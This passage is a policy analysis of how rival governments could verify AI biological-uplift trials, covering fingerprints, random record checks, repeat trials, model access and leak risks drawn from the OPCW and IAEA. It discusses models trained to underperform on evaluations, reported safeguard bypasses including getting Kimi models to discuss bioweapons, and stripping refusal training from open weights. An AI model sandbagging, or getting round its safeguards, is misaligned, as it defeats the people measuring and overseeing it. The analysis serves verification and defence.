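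The sponsor could still cheat by running several trials and opening only the one it liked. The parties would need to count only trials with fingerprints and require the sponsor to account for every set of fingerprints it submits. These rules would not catch a secret rehearsal, in which the sponsor could learn which tasks or settings gave the answer it wanted before committing to them.

#### How many records to open

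Once the trial is over, the rival would choose some records at random and ask the sponsor to open them. If the sponsor has altered 10 of 153 records since lodging the fingerprints, and the rival opens 20, the chance that all 20 are untouched is

(143/153) × (142/152) × … × (124/134) ≈ 0.24

so the rival catches at least one altered record about 76% of the time. The mismatch would be plain to any computer, so nobody has to judge whether the handwriting looks forged. The table gives the chance of catching at least one for other cases.

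| Records altered, out of 153 | Rival opens 20 | Rival opens 40 | Rival opens 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 26% | 52% |
| 4 | 43% | 71% | 95% |
| 10 | 76% | 96% | over 99% |
| 20 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

When successes are rare, altering a few records can change a trial's result. Active Site's trial had four successes out of 77 in the model group and five out of 76 in the internet group. A sponsor could make the model group's success rate more than twice the internet group's by altering four records. For example, turning one failure in the model group into a success and three successes in the internet group into failures would make the model group's rate about 2.5 times as high. Checking 20 records at random would expose the fraud less than half the time.

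A rival could do better by also opening every claimed success, of which this example has only seven, including the invented one. The three hidden successes would be harder to find among the 146 reported failures. The parties could also require the whole confidence interval, not just the ratio, to clear an agreed level, which would make fraud harder because the sponsor would have to alter more records.

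The Trilateral Initiative's working group based its sample sizes on the view that diverting about 1% of the monitored material might be strategically significant. In a trial of 153 people, 1% is one or two records. To have a 90% chance of catching a single altered record, a rival would have to open 138 of the 153. Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* argues that warhead inspectors must accept some uncertainty, because absolute confirmation would mean opening the weapon. A rival checking a trial would also have to accept some uncertainty, but could easily reduce it by insisting on bigger trials.

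Neither side should control the draw, because the rival might pick the records most useful to its own AI developers and the sponsor would avoid the altered ones. The two sides can use commitments here as well. Each chooses a secret number and gives the other the number's fingerprint, and then both reveal their numbers. The sum, which neither side can steer, determines which records the sponsor must open.

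#### Honest files and staged trials

A commitment proves that a record has not changed since the sponsor sealed it, but not that the record was genuine to begin with. A sponsor could invent a participant's notebook and then send a valid fingerprint of it.

The rival in the earlier example expected false alarms for 400 of 800 harmless models, so it put only a 32% chance on an alarm being true. Suppose it expects half of those false alarms to come from records altered after the results were known, and half from staged trials. If opening 20 records catches 76% of the false alarms caused by alteration, about 248 false alarms remain, and the rival's belief in an alarm rises to 43%. If the risk of exposure deterred late alteration altogether, its belief would rise to 49%. Opening records costs almost no money, but it would raise belief much less if the rival worried mostly about staged trials.

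Staging a trial takes accomplices, which gives the rival another way to detect the deception. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six layers, and describe both as relatively simple and precedented. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If a sponsor told all 153 volunteers to fake their work, and each had an independent 2% chance of telling someone, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%.

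The most worrying fraud needs far fewer people. A sponsor that wanted to report "not crossed" could give honest volunteers a model with poor instructions, or one that a few engineers had trained to give slightly worse advice on biology. The volunteers would do their best and would know of nobody who had done anything wrong. Every fingerprint would match, because the record would accurately describe a weak test. Petrie and colleagues say that making tests robust against models trained to underperform is a very difficult open problem, and that checking for such training while keeping the developer's secrets is also very difficult.

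Fingerprints can narrow this gap a little. If the sponsor has lodged a fingerprint of the model used in the trial, an enclave can later confirm whether the developer released the same model to the public. A sponsor that had weakened the model would have to release the weakened version or explain the mismatch. This check is little help with a model that only the government or the developer's own staff use. It also does not show how much effort went into elicitation. The settings file will show which tools the testers used, but someone who knows the model still has to judge whether better ones were available.

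The same goes for whether participants tried. A transcript with three lazy questions in four hours is easy to interpret, but a volunteer who asked many questions and ignored the answers might look much like one who found the work too hard. The sponsor could lodge attendance logs and laboratory video along with the notebooks, which would make idleness harder to hide but add to the material to be reviewed.

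#### What the sponsor can safely open

Sampling works only if the sponsor can show the rival every record drawn. The most informative records are often the most hazardous, especially those of successes in the model group, which a rival that doubts an alarm will most want to see.

The sponsor could divide each file into parts and lodge a separate fingerprint for each part. It could then open a notebook's dates, attempts and outcomes while keeping the names of materials sealed. The agreement would have to specify which parts may stay sealed, or a dishonest sponsor could falsely cite safety to seal whatever it had altered. It would also have to treat a refusal to open an agreed part as a failed check, even if the sponsor claimed to have lost the file.

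A laboratory trial can use harmless proxy tasks, which make its records safer to open. In a planning trial such as Anthropic's, the transcripts contain the attack plan, so the sponsor could safely open little more than the scores and attendance records. An enclave could still check that the sealed transcripts matched their fingerprints and that the model under test had produced the replies, but the rival could not tell from these checks whether the plans were any good.

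## Repeating the trial instead of inspecting it

A rival that doubts the sponsor's record could run its own trial. The sponsor would supply the trial design and access to the model, and the rival would recruit volunteers, watch them work and count the successes. The two governments would not have to exchange notebooks or agree on a reviewer or a brand of chip.

Repeating the trial also guards against frauds that a reviewer or a fingerprint can miss. A sponsor can invent participants in its own trial but not in the rival's. If the sponsor's testers made little effort because their government wanted to keep training its AI models, the rival's testers can try harder.

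In the earlier example, an alarm from a doubtful sponsor raised the rival's belief in a crossing from 20% to 32%. Suppose the rival then runs its own trial, which would detect a real crossing 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Confirming the alarm would raise the rival's belief to 88%, and finding nothing would lower it to 9%. A small trial can back up an alarm much better than it can refute one. With only a 36% chance of detecting a crossing, about what Active Site had, a confirmation would still raise the rival's belief to 77%, but finding nothing would only lower it to 24%.

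### Access to the same model

The rival has to test the same model, with its safeguards in the same state, as in the original trial. Active Site's volunteers used models without safety classifiers, so a rival that bought an ordinary subscription would be measuring the classifiers along with the model.

This mattered less in 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from that year's models, despite the safeguards. Some filters have since become much stricter. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026), a researcher describes asking several models a routine question about a method for analysing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while all the Chinese models he tried answered.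 An opinion piece in Semafor, *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, complains that Fable 5 hands even simple biology questions to a weaker model. A rival that tested the public version of Fable 5 would therefore partly be testing the weaker model.

Government testers get round this with the developers' help. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute CAISI measured leading American models' abilities with their filters switched off. Allies can hope for similar help, though a Chinese institute could hardly expect it. According to the Hindustan Times, Google DeepMind is looking to give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to its most advanced Gemini models.

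#### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter.

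Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed showed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the government's action the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced model.

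The department first let "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June, as Gokkoyun (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on releasing future models and to report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

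The dispute was about cybersecurity and began with a model whose filters were on. A government that barred all foreigners from that model over one reported bypass would have to change its position greatly before giving Chinese testers a version with the filters off. Even Mythos 5, which has only some safeguards lifted, is available only to selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*.

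An agreement could make an exception. The commerce secretary's letter said that exporting the models no longer required a licence, but if the department restored the controls, it could presumably license a named institute for one trial. The sponsor would also have to promise not to cut off access halfway. The June suspension lasted nearly three weeks, which would have wrecked an eight-week trial, and a sponsor might be tempted to stop a trial that was going badly for it.

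If the rival used the model over the internet, the developer could read the questions the rival's volunteers asked. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. Giving the rival a copy of the model instead would hand over what the sponsor most wants to protect. A secure enclave in a third country might avoid both problems, but the hardware may not stay secure if a hostile state can take it apart.

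### Models that any state can test

None of this applies to open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that define the model, for anyone to download. Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight, and the US government tests them without asking permission. CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. The British and American institutes also published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which did not cover biology.

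CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, so the developer could neither watch the tests nor substitute another model. Users can also alter the weights of open-weight models to undo the training that makes them refuse requests. A Chinese state laboratory could do the same with an American open-weight model.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. The test did not check whether the answers were right, so it shows little about how much the model would help a beginner. CAISI could test the same copy of the model with volunteers at any time.

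The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Testing the weights might therefore miss a model that gave slightly weaker advice on biology.

Chinese developers publish little that could fill the gap. Z.ai reported no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2. Many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. But after Mindgard, a private security firm, got Moonshot's Kimi models to discuss biological weapons, Moonshot said it was reviewing the findings and welcomed outside testing, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*.

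Open access may not last, either. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that a draft Chinese export rule could restrict the use abroad of models deemed "world-leading". They also quote Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who expects models to soon have enough biological ability to do real harm.

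A rival could instead repeat the trial on its own best model with the safeguards off, without needing anyone's permission. If that model gave beginners a dangerous amount of help, the rival would have a direct reason to stop training, even if it distrusted the sponsor. But a reassuring result would be weak evidence that a stronger foreign model was safe. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, so a state that waited until its own model showed the danger might halt eight months late.

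### How two honest trials can disagree

DeepSeek's own report made V4 look only about two months behind. Both sides tested the same model, and CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Their conclusions differed by six months because they chose different tests, so neither side needs to have lied. DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which V4 roughly matched the American leaders, while CAISI used a set it had fixed in advance, including software problems it had never published.

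The results of trials with people can differ by much more. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had only the internet with novices who also had several leading models, using eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people without a science background alternated between the two conditions. Another 47 had science training and programming skills, and each worked in one condition, usually on a single long task. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

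Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with internet access had attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. Active Site tested models of the same generation in the laboratory and found no significant difference. The upper end of its interval was 2.62, just below the lower end of the other study's. A government that took both ratios as measures of the same "uplift" would conclude that one team had made a mistake.

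Zhang and colleagues' trial is better evidence about access to knowledge, because a participant can score a point on a written test by copying a correct answer from a model. In a laboratory, he still has to choose materials, carry out each step and notice when something has gone wrong, so Active Site's trial is better evidence about what beginners can do with the knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge several weaknesses. One of the models, Claude Opus 4, became available halfway through the study, though only 11% of participants used it. A few participants found some of the questions posted online. Participants knew which condition they were in, and the researchers could not rule out that some in the internet condition used a chatbot elsewhere. Participants on one design task received the key scientific paper, which probably shrank the models' advantage.

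An even smaller trial gave different results depending on whether second attempts were counted. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to make a protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished, a ratio of 3. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, a ratio of 1.3. If the threshold were doubling a novice's success rate, the model would cross it after the first attempt but not after the second. With five people in each group, neither ratio means much, and the researchers presented the study as a pilot.

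Two governments that ran identical trials could still disagree by chance. If a model doubled the odds of success, and each trial had a 36% chance of detecting that effect, the governments would reach opposite conclusions about 46% of the time. Both would miss the effect about 41% of the time.

Two governments that each run the trial can get a more precise estimate by combining their data. Suppose each finds 15 successes among 50 people with the model and 8 among 50 without it. In each trial, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from about 0.9 to 4.0, so neither government can rule out that the model makes no difference. Together they have 30 successes against 16, with 100 people in each group, and the interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, which excludes a ratio of 1. But each government would then have to believe the other's count, and repeating the trial was supposed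 to make that unnecessary.

### What the two sides would have to fix in advance

A shared protocol would prevent many of these disagreements, but only if it went into detail.

| To agree beforehand | How it could otherwise produce a false disagreement |
|---|---|
| Who counts as a novice | Zhang and colleagues' biology novices included expert red-teamers, who know how to get answers from a model |
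| Practice with AI before the trial | In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat novices who had the same models, so users' skill matters |
| The kind of task | Written answers and laboratory work can give very different ratios |
| Attempts and help from staff | A second attempt cut the Los Alamos ratio from 3 to 1.3, and staff there also helped people who got stuck |
| Model version and settings | Laboratories may run a compressed copy of a model, or a later version of it |
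| The control group's internet | Search engines now show AI-written summaries, which Zhang and colleagues' controls had to avoid |
| Language | A model may give better advice in English than in Chinese |
| Number of participants | A small trial can easily miss a real effect |

The two sides could test the protocol on an open-weight model and correct it before any alarm. Since both would have the same weights, any large difference between their results would come from the people, the tasks or chance.

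Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a checklist for the tasks. Each task should be safe even if the participant makes a mistake, and it should resemble a step in a realistic threat. Its measure of success should not depend on an observer's opinion. It should have separate stages, so that someone who fails the first can still try the next, and be hard enough that few or no people finish it without AI.

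A threshold based on a ratio works poorly for hard tasks. If nobody in the control group succeeds and one person with the model does, the ratio is infinite. A threshold in percentage points, such as "15 more people in every hundred succeed", would avoid this.

Romero-Severson and colleagues would rather abandon formal significance tests, because people vary so much and trials are so small. They want researchers to describe in detail where and how a model helped. That is good advice for learning how uplift works, but a government can't easily order companies to stop training because of a description that a rival state interprets differently.

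The protocol would have to base the trial's size on how hard the tasks are. A trial needs about 82 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%, and about 435 to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. Active Site's success rates were close to 5%.

### Cost, staff and time

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to a February 2026 post for METR by one of the people who ran it. Any government could afford that, though it would take almost a fifth of CAISI's expected budget for 2026. The author thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise such work. Four people spent more than a year on this trial, designing and piloting tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting the 153 volunteers.

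A rival that starts from nothing after an alarm would therefore be far too late. Even the eight weeks in the laboratory are long by AI companies' standards, and four new frontier models appeared during that time. The author proposes running large trials about twice a year, with cheaper automated tests in between. Most of the costs are fixed, so a rival with a standing team could fairly easily add the sponsor's model to its next trial.

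This schedule assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, as the post acknowledges. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Finding a danger late is therefore most harmful for the models that a rival can test most easily, though a halt could still stop the training of their successors.

States could handle the delay with a temporary halt. When a sponsor reported a crossing, both sides would stop the agreed training for, say, three months while the rival ran its own trial. The halt would continue only if the rival confirmed the finding. A false alarm would then delay the rival's training by three months at most, provided the agreement limited how often a sponsor could raise one.

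But the rival wants to resume training, so it has a reason to find no uplift. It could recruit bored volunteers, teach them little about the model or pick tasks that nobody can finish, and then report the results accurately. The sponsor would have no more reason to believe that result than the rival had to believe the first. Repeating the trial settles the question only for the government that repeats it, and only if that government wants to know the answer. To convince the sponsor as well, the rival would have to let the sponsor's observers in, or seal its own record and open parts of it.

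### The hazard of more trials

Each new team adds another set of transcripts and notebooks, and more people who know how to get biological help from a model. If each team's record had a 3% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with two teams and 26% with ten. For a closed model, each team would also need an unfiltered version, which an attacker would want more than any transcript. With an open-weight model, extra teams barely increase the risk of an attacker getting an unfiltered version, since anyone can already remove the safeguards.

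The danger of repeating a trial depends heavily on the kind of trial. A second laboratory trial with harmless tasks mostly adds records of beginners learning ordinary techniques, and an independent check seems well worth that risk. A second planning trial adds another collection of attack plans, and perhaps another group of people who have practised writing them. The parties could repeat only the laboratory trials with harmless tasks and have reviewers inspect the planning trials.

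## Would the details help a rival, and could shared secrets be kept?

Most ways of backing up a trial result involve showing someone outside the sponsor's government more of the record or the model. The risk depends on whether a rival state would learn anything new and whether the people who see the details can keep them secret. There is little evidence on either question, and much of it comes from chemical and nuclear inspections.

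### What a state's biologists would learn

An amateur attacker mostly lacks practical experience. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Michael Imperiale, an emeritus microbiology professor at the University of Michigan, cautions that producing a working virus takes more than the right genetic material. Someone also has to work out why an experiment failed and what to change next time.

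A government can hire people who are good at troubleshooting virology experiments, the skill that SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures with 322 questions. According to the Hindustan Times article, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and novices with AI models scored 28%. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, about as well as teams of the top virologists. A state that can assemble such a team, or run a strong open-weight model, can get better advice than most novices' transcripts contain. The novices scored only about half as high as the models did alone, so their chats are also a poor guide to using a model well.

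In the earlier example of a four-step attack, better information about the hard step raised a lone attacker's chance of success from about 7% to 36%. A state's scientists would gain less. If they had a 90% chance at every step, their overall chance would be about 66%, and a record that made one step certain would raise it only to 73%. They would also have the resources to try again.

American officials think several states have relevant programmes. The US State Department's (2025) report on compliance with arms control agreements has entries on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department said China's military had continued biological and toxin research with possible military uses in 2024, partly with the help of AI. It also said that research in the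 other three countries raised concerns about their compliance.

All four deny breaking the convention. In its *Explanatory Note* (2025), a reply to nuclear inspectors, Iran's mission in Vienna says that Iran rejects acquiring, producing, stockpiling or using any weapon of mass destruction. Russia has in turn accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Washington denies.

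Outsiders have few ways to settle these disputes. Arms Control Today reported that in 2005 the State Department named six countries, including Cuba and Syria, as possessing or pursuing biological arms. Neither Cuba nor Syria has an entry in the biological section of the 2025 report. A senior official admitted in 2005 that verifying compliance was a "real challenge".

For a US-China exchange, the dispute over whether China has a biological weapons programme matters less than it seems. If the American account is right, China's military already has the biologists. If the Chinese denial is right, there is no programme for a transcript to help, and China still has excellent civilian biologists. A weaker state or an organised group might learn more. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed in its attempts to cause mass harm with biological agents.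 Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, told the Hindustan Times that nobody knows which actor will try to exploit AI's biological abilities first.

A planning trial also carries a diplomatic risk, because its record contains attack plans written at an American company's request. The convention allows work with a protective purpose, such as measuring a danger in order to guard against it, but a hostile government could quote the plans selectively and accuse the sponsor of weapons research. This is another reason to keep planning trials out of any exchange between rivals.

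### What a state's AI engineers would learn

The record is probably worth more to a rival's AI industry. It shows which kinds of work the model does well, and if the model is unreleased, the rival may have no other way to find out. It also shows how the testers got the best results from the model, and the rival could try the same methods on its own models.

The Active Site recount is the best evidence of how much a reader can learn about a model's weaknesses. The errors Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts would be little use to a thief now, because newer models no longer make several of them. But a rival weighing a conditional halt would see the record within weeks, while the model was still current, and a halt on training would keep it current for longer.

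A rival could also train its own model to imitate the answers, a method called distillation. If each of Active Site's 77 participants with AI had sent a model 30 messages a day for 39 days, the transcripts would hold about 90,000 exchanges. Many would be beginners' questions with mistaken answers, and a rival could collect better material by subscribing to the public product. But if the trial used a model without safety filters, the transcripts would include answers that no subscriber could get.

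The settings file could also help engineers improve other models. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could probably share the software for running evaluations without this risk, as long as they left out the sensitive tests and elicitation techniques. A common testing program would at least show that both sides had counted the same way.

If these judgements are right, the sponsor should protect the tasks and transcripts mainly from terrorists and the settings mainly from the rival's developers.

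| What a rival would gain | Routes that look better | Routes that look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Little biology and little about the model | Supervised reading by the rival's institute | Enclaves, whose cost and hardware problems would buy little extra protection |
| Little biology but a lot about the model | An international panel without the rival's AI engineers; enclaves that release only agreed answers | Supervised reading of settings and transcripts; a repeat trial on a closed model, which exposes it for weeks |
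| Dangerous biology as well | Laboratory trials with harmless tasks; enclaves | Any reading of planning trials by foreign experts |

If the record contained instructions, publishing more of it would still be unattractive in every row, because lone attackers, whom states don't need to imitate, could read it too.

#### Measuring what readers gain

A government could test these guesses by running an uplift trial that measures the effect of the record instead of the AI model. The safest material would come from a finished trial with harmless tasks and outdated models, such as Active Site's. Officials would sanitise the record as they would for a rival, then randomly divide a group of government biologists in two. Everyone would get the public literature and a current model, but only half would get the record. The biologists would say which steps would defeat a novice and how to get the novice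 past them, and graders would mark their answers without knowing who had read the record. If the two groups scored about the same, trained biologists would have learned little from the record. The government could repeat the trial with novices to measure what an attacker would gain from a leak.

AI engineers would need a different exercise. Two teams would try to raise an open-weight model's score on biology questions that neither had seen, but only one would have the sponsor's settings file. If the team without the file took five weeks to reach a score that the other reached in two, disclosure would shorten the sponsor's lead by about three weeks. That is less than a tenth of the eight-month gap that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4. A government could then decide whether a credible finding was worth that loss.

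Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes an exercise in which forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged into a much narrower range after they saw Active Site's results and one another's estimates. Because they saw both together, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the results alone. Participants in a reading exercise should therefore work separately until they have submitted their answers.

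The volunteers would be the sponsor's own citizens or allies. They might have a skill that the rival's programme lacks, so a passage they find useless could still help the rival. A sponsor that wanted to avoid sharing could also choose volunteers likely to exaggerate the danger. Two governments could reduce both problems by each running the exercise on the same harmless record and comparing the scores.

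### The OPCW's leaks

The OPCW has faced attacks from outside and leaks from its own staff. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers in The Hague with a hired car full of hacking equipment, parked beside the OPCW's headquarters. The Dutch government expelled them, and in October it said publicly that they had been trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network while the organisation was working on the Salisbury poisoning and an alleged chemical attack at Douma in Syria. They had also planned to go on to the Swiss laboratory at Spiez. Russia rejected the accusation, and Lavrov called the visit a routine trip.

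The Dutch stopped the operation before it succeeded, so it shows that the OPCW was a target but is little evidence of how well the OPCW's own defences work. American prosecutors charged the same four men, among others, over earlier thefts from anti-doping organisations. In those cases the hackers published athletes' medical records. A state that stole a trial record might likewise publish parts of it to embarrass an American AI company, and attackers could then read them too.

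The Douma leak came from people who had legitimate access. An OPCW team investigated the alleged attack of 7 April 2018 and concluded in March 2019 that a toxic chemical containing chlorine had probably been used. Two months later, a website run by academics critical of the investigation published an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found at the scene. The assessment suggested that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would have supported the Syrian and Russian claim that rebels had staged the attack.

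The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes how the organisation lost control of the material. Outside investigators hired by the OPCW interviewed 29 people and found that the inspector who wrote the assessment had recruited university professors to help him, against instructions. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but it contained documents from the highest of the OPCW's three secrecy levels. He also showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. A second inspector kept discussing highly classified parts of the inquiry with staff after he left. Both men had signed secrecy agreements, and both refused to cooperate with the investigators. The investigators could not establish who had sent the document to the website.

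The dispute soon shifted from the leak to the finding. A man known as "Alex", whom others described as a member of the Douma team, reportedly called the OPCW's reports "scientifically impoverished, procedurally irregular and possibly fraudulent". Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) notes that he made no public statement and that sympathetic third parties relayed his allegations. The man who wrote the engineering assessment took his case to members of the UN Security Council. According to a document circulated by the United Nations (2020), he said that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had happened. He denied being a whistleblower and said he held the OPCW in the highest regard.

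The OPCW replied that the first inspector had played a minor part and had not seen witness interviews, laboratory results or the work of three outside engineering experts. It said the second had left before most of the analysis. According to SABC News, its director-general, Fernando Arias, added that the assessment touched on who was to blame, which was outside that team's mandate. The Courage Foundation's *Additional background information regarding the OPCW FFM investigation* defended the critics, arguing that later work could not excuse leaving the original scientific objections unresolved. In April 2020 Syria's mission to the OPCW (2020) submitted formal questions about the leak inquiry and asked for public answers.

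The OPCW has stood by its conclusion. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Syria's government and Russia continued to deny it.

A review panel for uplift trials could have the same problem. Reviewers who thought the majority had suppressed their objections might feel justified in making the evidence public, and the most persuasive evidence could be transcripts. The panel's published vote counts and confidential annex would reduce that temptation, as long as the sponsor could not edit the annex.

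The OPCW responded by making confidentiality training compulsory, requiring annual declarations from staff and comparing its rules with those of six other organisations. Those measures may prevent careless disclosure, but people who believe they are exposing a fraud may break the rules anyway.

### Iran and the IAEA

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites in states that would often rather keep it out. Iran has complained for years that information it gives the agency reaches newspapers and Iran's enemies.

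In August 2015 the Associated Press obtained a confidential arrangement for checking Iran's Parchin military site, under which Iranians would collect the samples themselves. Iran's ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) protested that Iran would not accept leaks "by anyone", according to Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report*. Many American critics of the nuclear deal then attacked the arrangement as self-inspection. Governments that agree on secret rules for reading a trial record should expect someone to publish them and choose rules they can defend in public.

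In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, another Iranian envoy, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the media received the agency's reports before it had declassified them, and that its reports to member states contained too much detail. He had a point. In June 2025 Francois Murphy of Reuters described a confidential report that the agency had sent to its members only nine days earlier.

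That report accused Iran of violating the agency's secrecy. The IAEA said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Iran called the accusation slanderous. The documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report*. A sponsor that got a panel's questions in advance could likewise prepare its answers or tidy the notebooks. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director-general, said the incident dated back several years, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Other governments therefore learned of the theft long after it happened.

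Iran's complaints have since become more serious. In an April 2026 letter to the United Nations, Iran's Foreign Ministry accused Grossi of disclosing sensitive information about its nuclear programme in media interviews and warned that this could help further attacks. *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), from the state news agency IRNA, claims that earlier breaches helped saboteurs strike sites under inspection. Outsiders can't confirm this, and Israel had other sources, including a large part of Iran's nuclear archive, which its agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

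Still, a state has a strong reason to stop inspections if it believes they help its enemies choose bombing targets. After Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran refused to give the IAEA declarations about the affected sites or access to verify them. The agency told Iran in January 2026 that without these it would not be able to conclude that no nuclear material had gone to military use (IAEA, 2026). Because the refusal followed the attacks, leaks were at most part of the cause. A trial's sponsor could also stop cooperating with a review, whether it really feared leaks or was using them as an excuse.

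### What these bodies have kept secret

The OPCW and the IAEA have better records than their scandals alone suggest. Since 1997 the OPCW has received confidential declarations from its members and inspected thousands of industrial plants. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The IAEA has handled accounts of states' nuclear material since the Cold War. No publicly known leak from either organisation has given an attacker a working recipe for a weapon. The best-known leaks exposed disputes, findings and inspection arrangements.

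They also suggest that summaries spread more widely than technical files. The IAEA sends its reports to dozens of governments, any of which can pass a copy to a journalist, while far fewer people see an inspector's notes. In December 2002 the UN received an Iraqi weapons declaration of about 12,000 pages, some of which could have helped weapon makers. The five permanent members of the Security Council got the full text, and the ten elected members got an edited version. Within days a German newspaper had published the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. The names were politically embarrassing, but they were not what the editing was meant to protect.

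Even a perfect record would be only moderately reassuring. A body with a 10% chance of losing a dangerous file each year would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through the OPCW's 29 years without a loss. A successful theft might also never become public, especially if it involved the files that most interest spies, because both the thief and the victim would have reasons to conceal it.

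### The cost of a leaked transcript

A leaked inspection report can embarrass a government or help an enemy plan a strike, but most of its readers can do nothing with it. Advice that gets beginners past a difficult step could be useful to anyone, and the sponsor cannot recall it once copies circulate. The harm would also fall on countries that never agreed to the exchange.

Giving a record to another state would be dangerous even if its biologists learned nothing from it, because someone could steal the second copy. The forecasters who assessed Active Site's results expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high if a repeat trial showed fivefold uplift. Their estimate concerned models that many people can use, so one leaked file should matter much less. But a leaked file cannot be recalled, whereas an AI company can withdraw a model or strengthen its filters.

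Classified exchange lets the rival's experts study the evidence closely and return to it when new doubts arise, but it and any panel whose members take documents home lose most of their appeal if governments can't keep shared records secret. In that case, fingerprints and readings on the sponsor's territory would look better, because no foreign copy need exist. An enclave would also look better, but only if its hardware could withstand an attack by a state. Repeating the trial avoids handing over the original record but creates a second one to protect. Publishing the record of a laboratory trial with suitably harmless tasks removes most of the problem, because little in it would need protecting.

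The risk of a leak also grows with the time the copies are held. If foreign-held copies had a 2% chance of leaking each year, the risk would be about 33% over 20 years but only 4% over two. An agreement could require the rival to destroy its copies soon after a decision, while the sponsor kept the original and the rival kept the fingerprints. The rival might secretly keep a copy, though, and the sponsor would have no reliable way to detect it.

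#### Testing whether the secrets would stay secret

Before sharing any real records, the two governments could test the proposed storage rules with a fake trial file that contained no useful biology. Each would hire a team to try to obtain the file over six months by hacking, bribery or deception, within agreed limits. Each authorised reader would get a copy with slightly different wording, so that the governments could trace a leaked passage to its source. If a team got the file, the governments could fix the weakness without having lost any real secrets.

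The OPCW and the IAEA could also give member states a confidential count of known breaches, with each file's secrecy level, how it got out and how long the loss took to discover. Negotiators could then estimate the risk of leaks separately for technical files and widely circulated reports.

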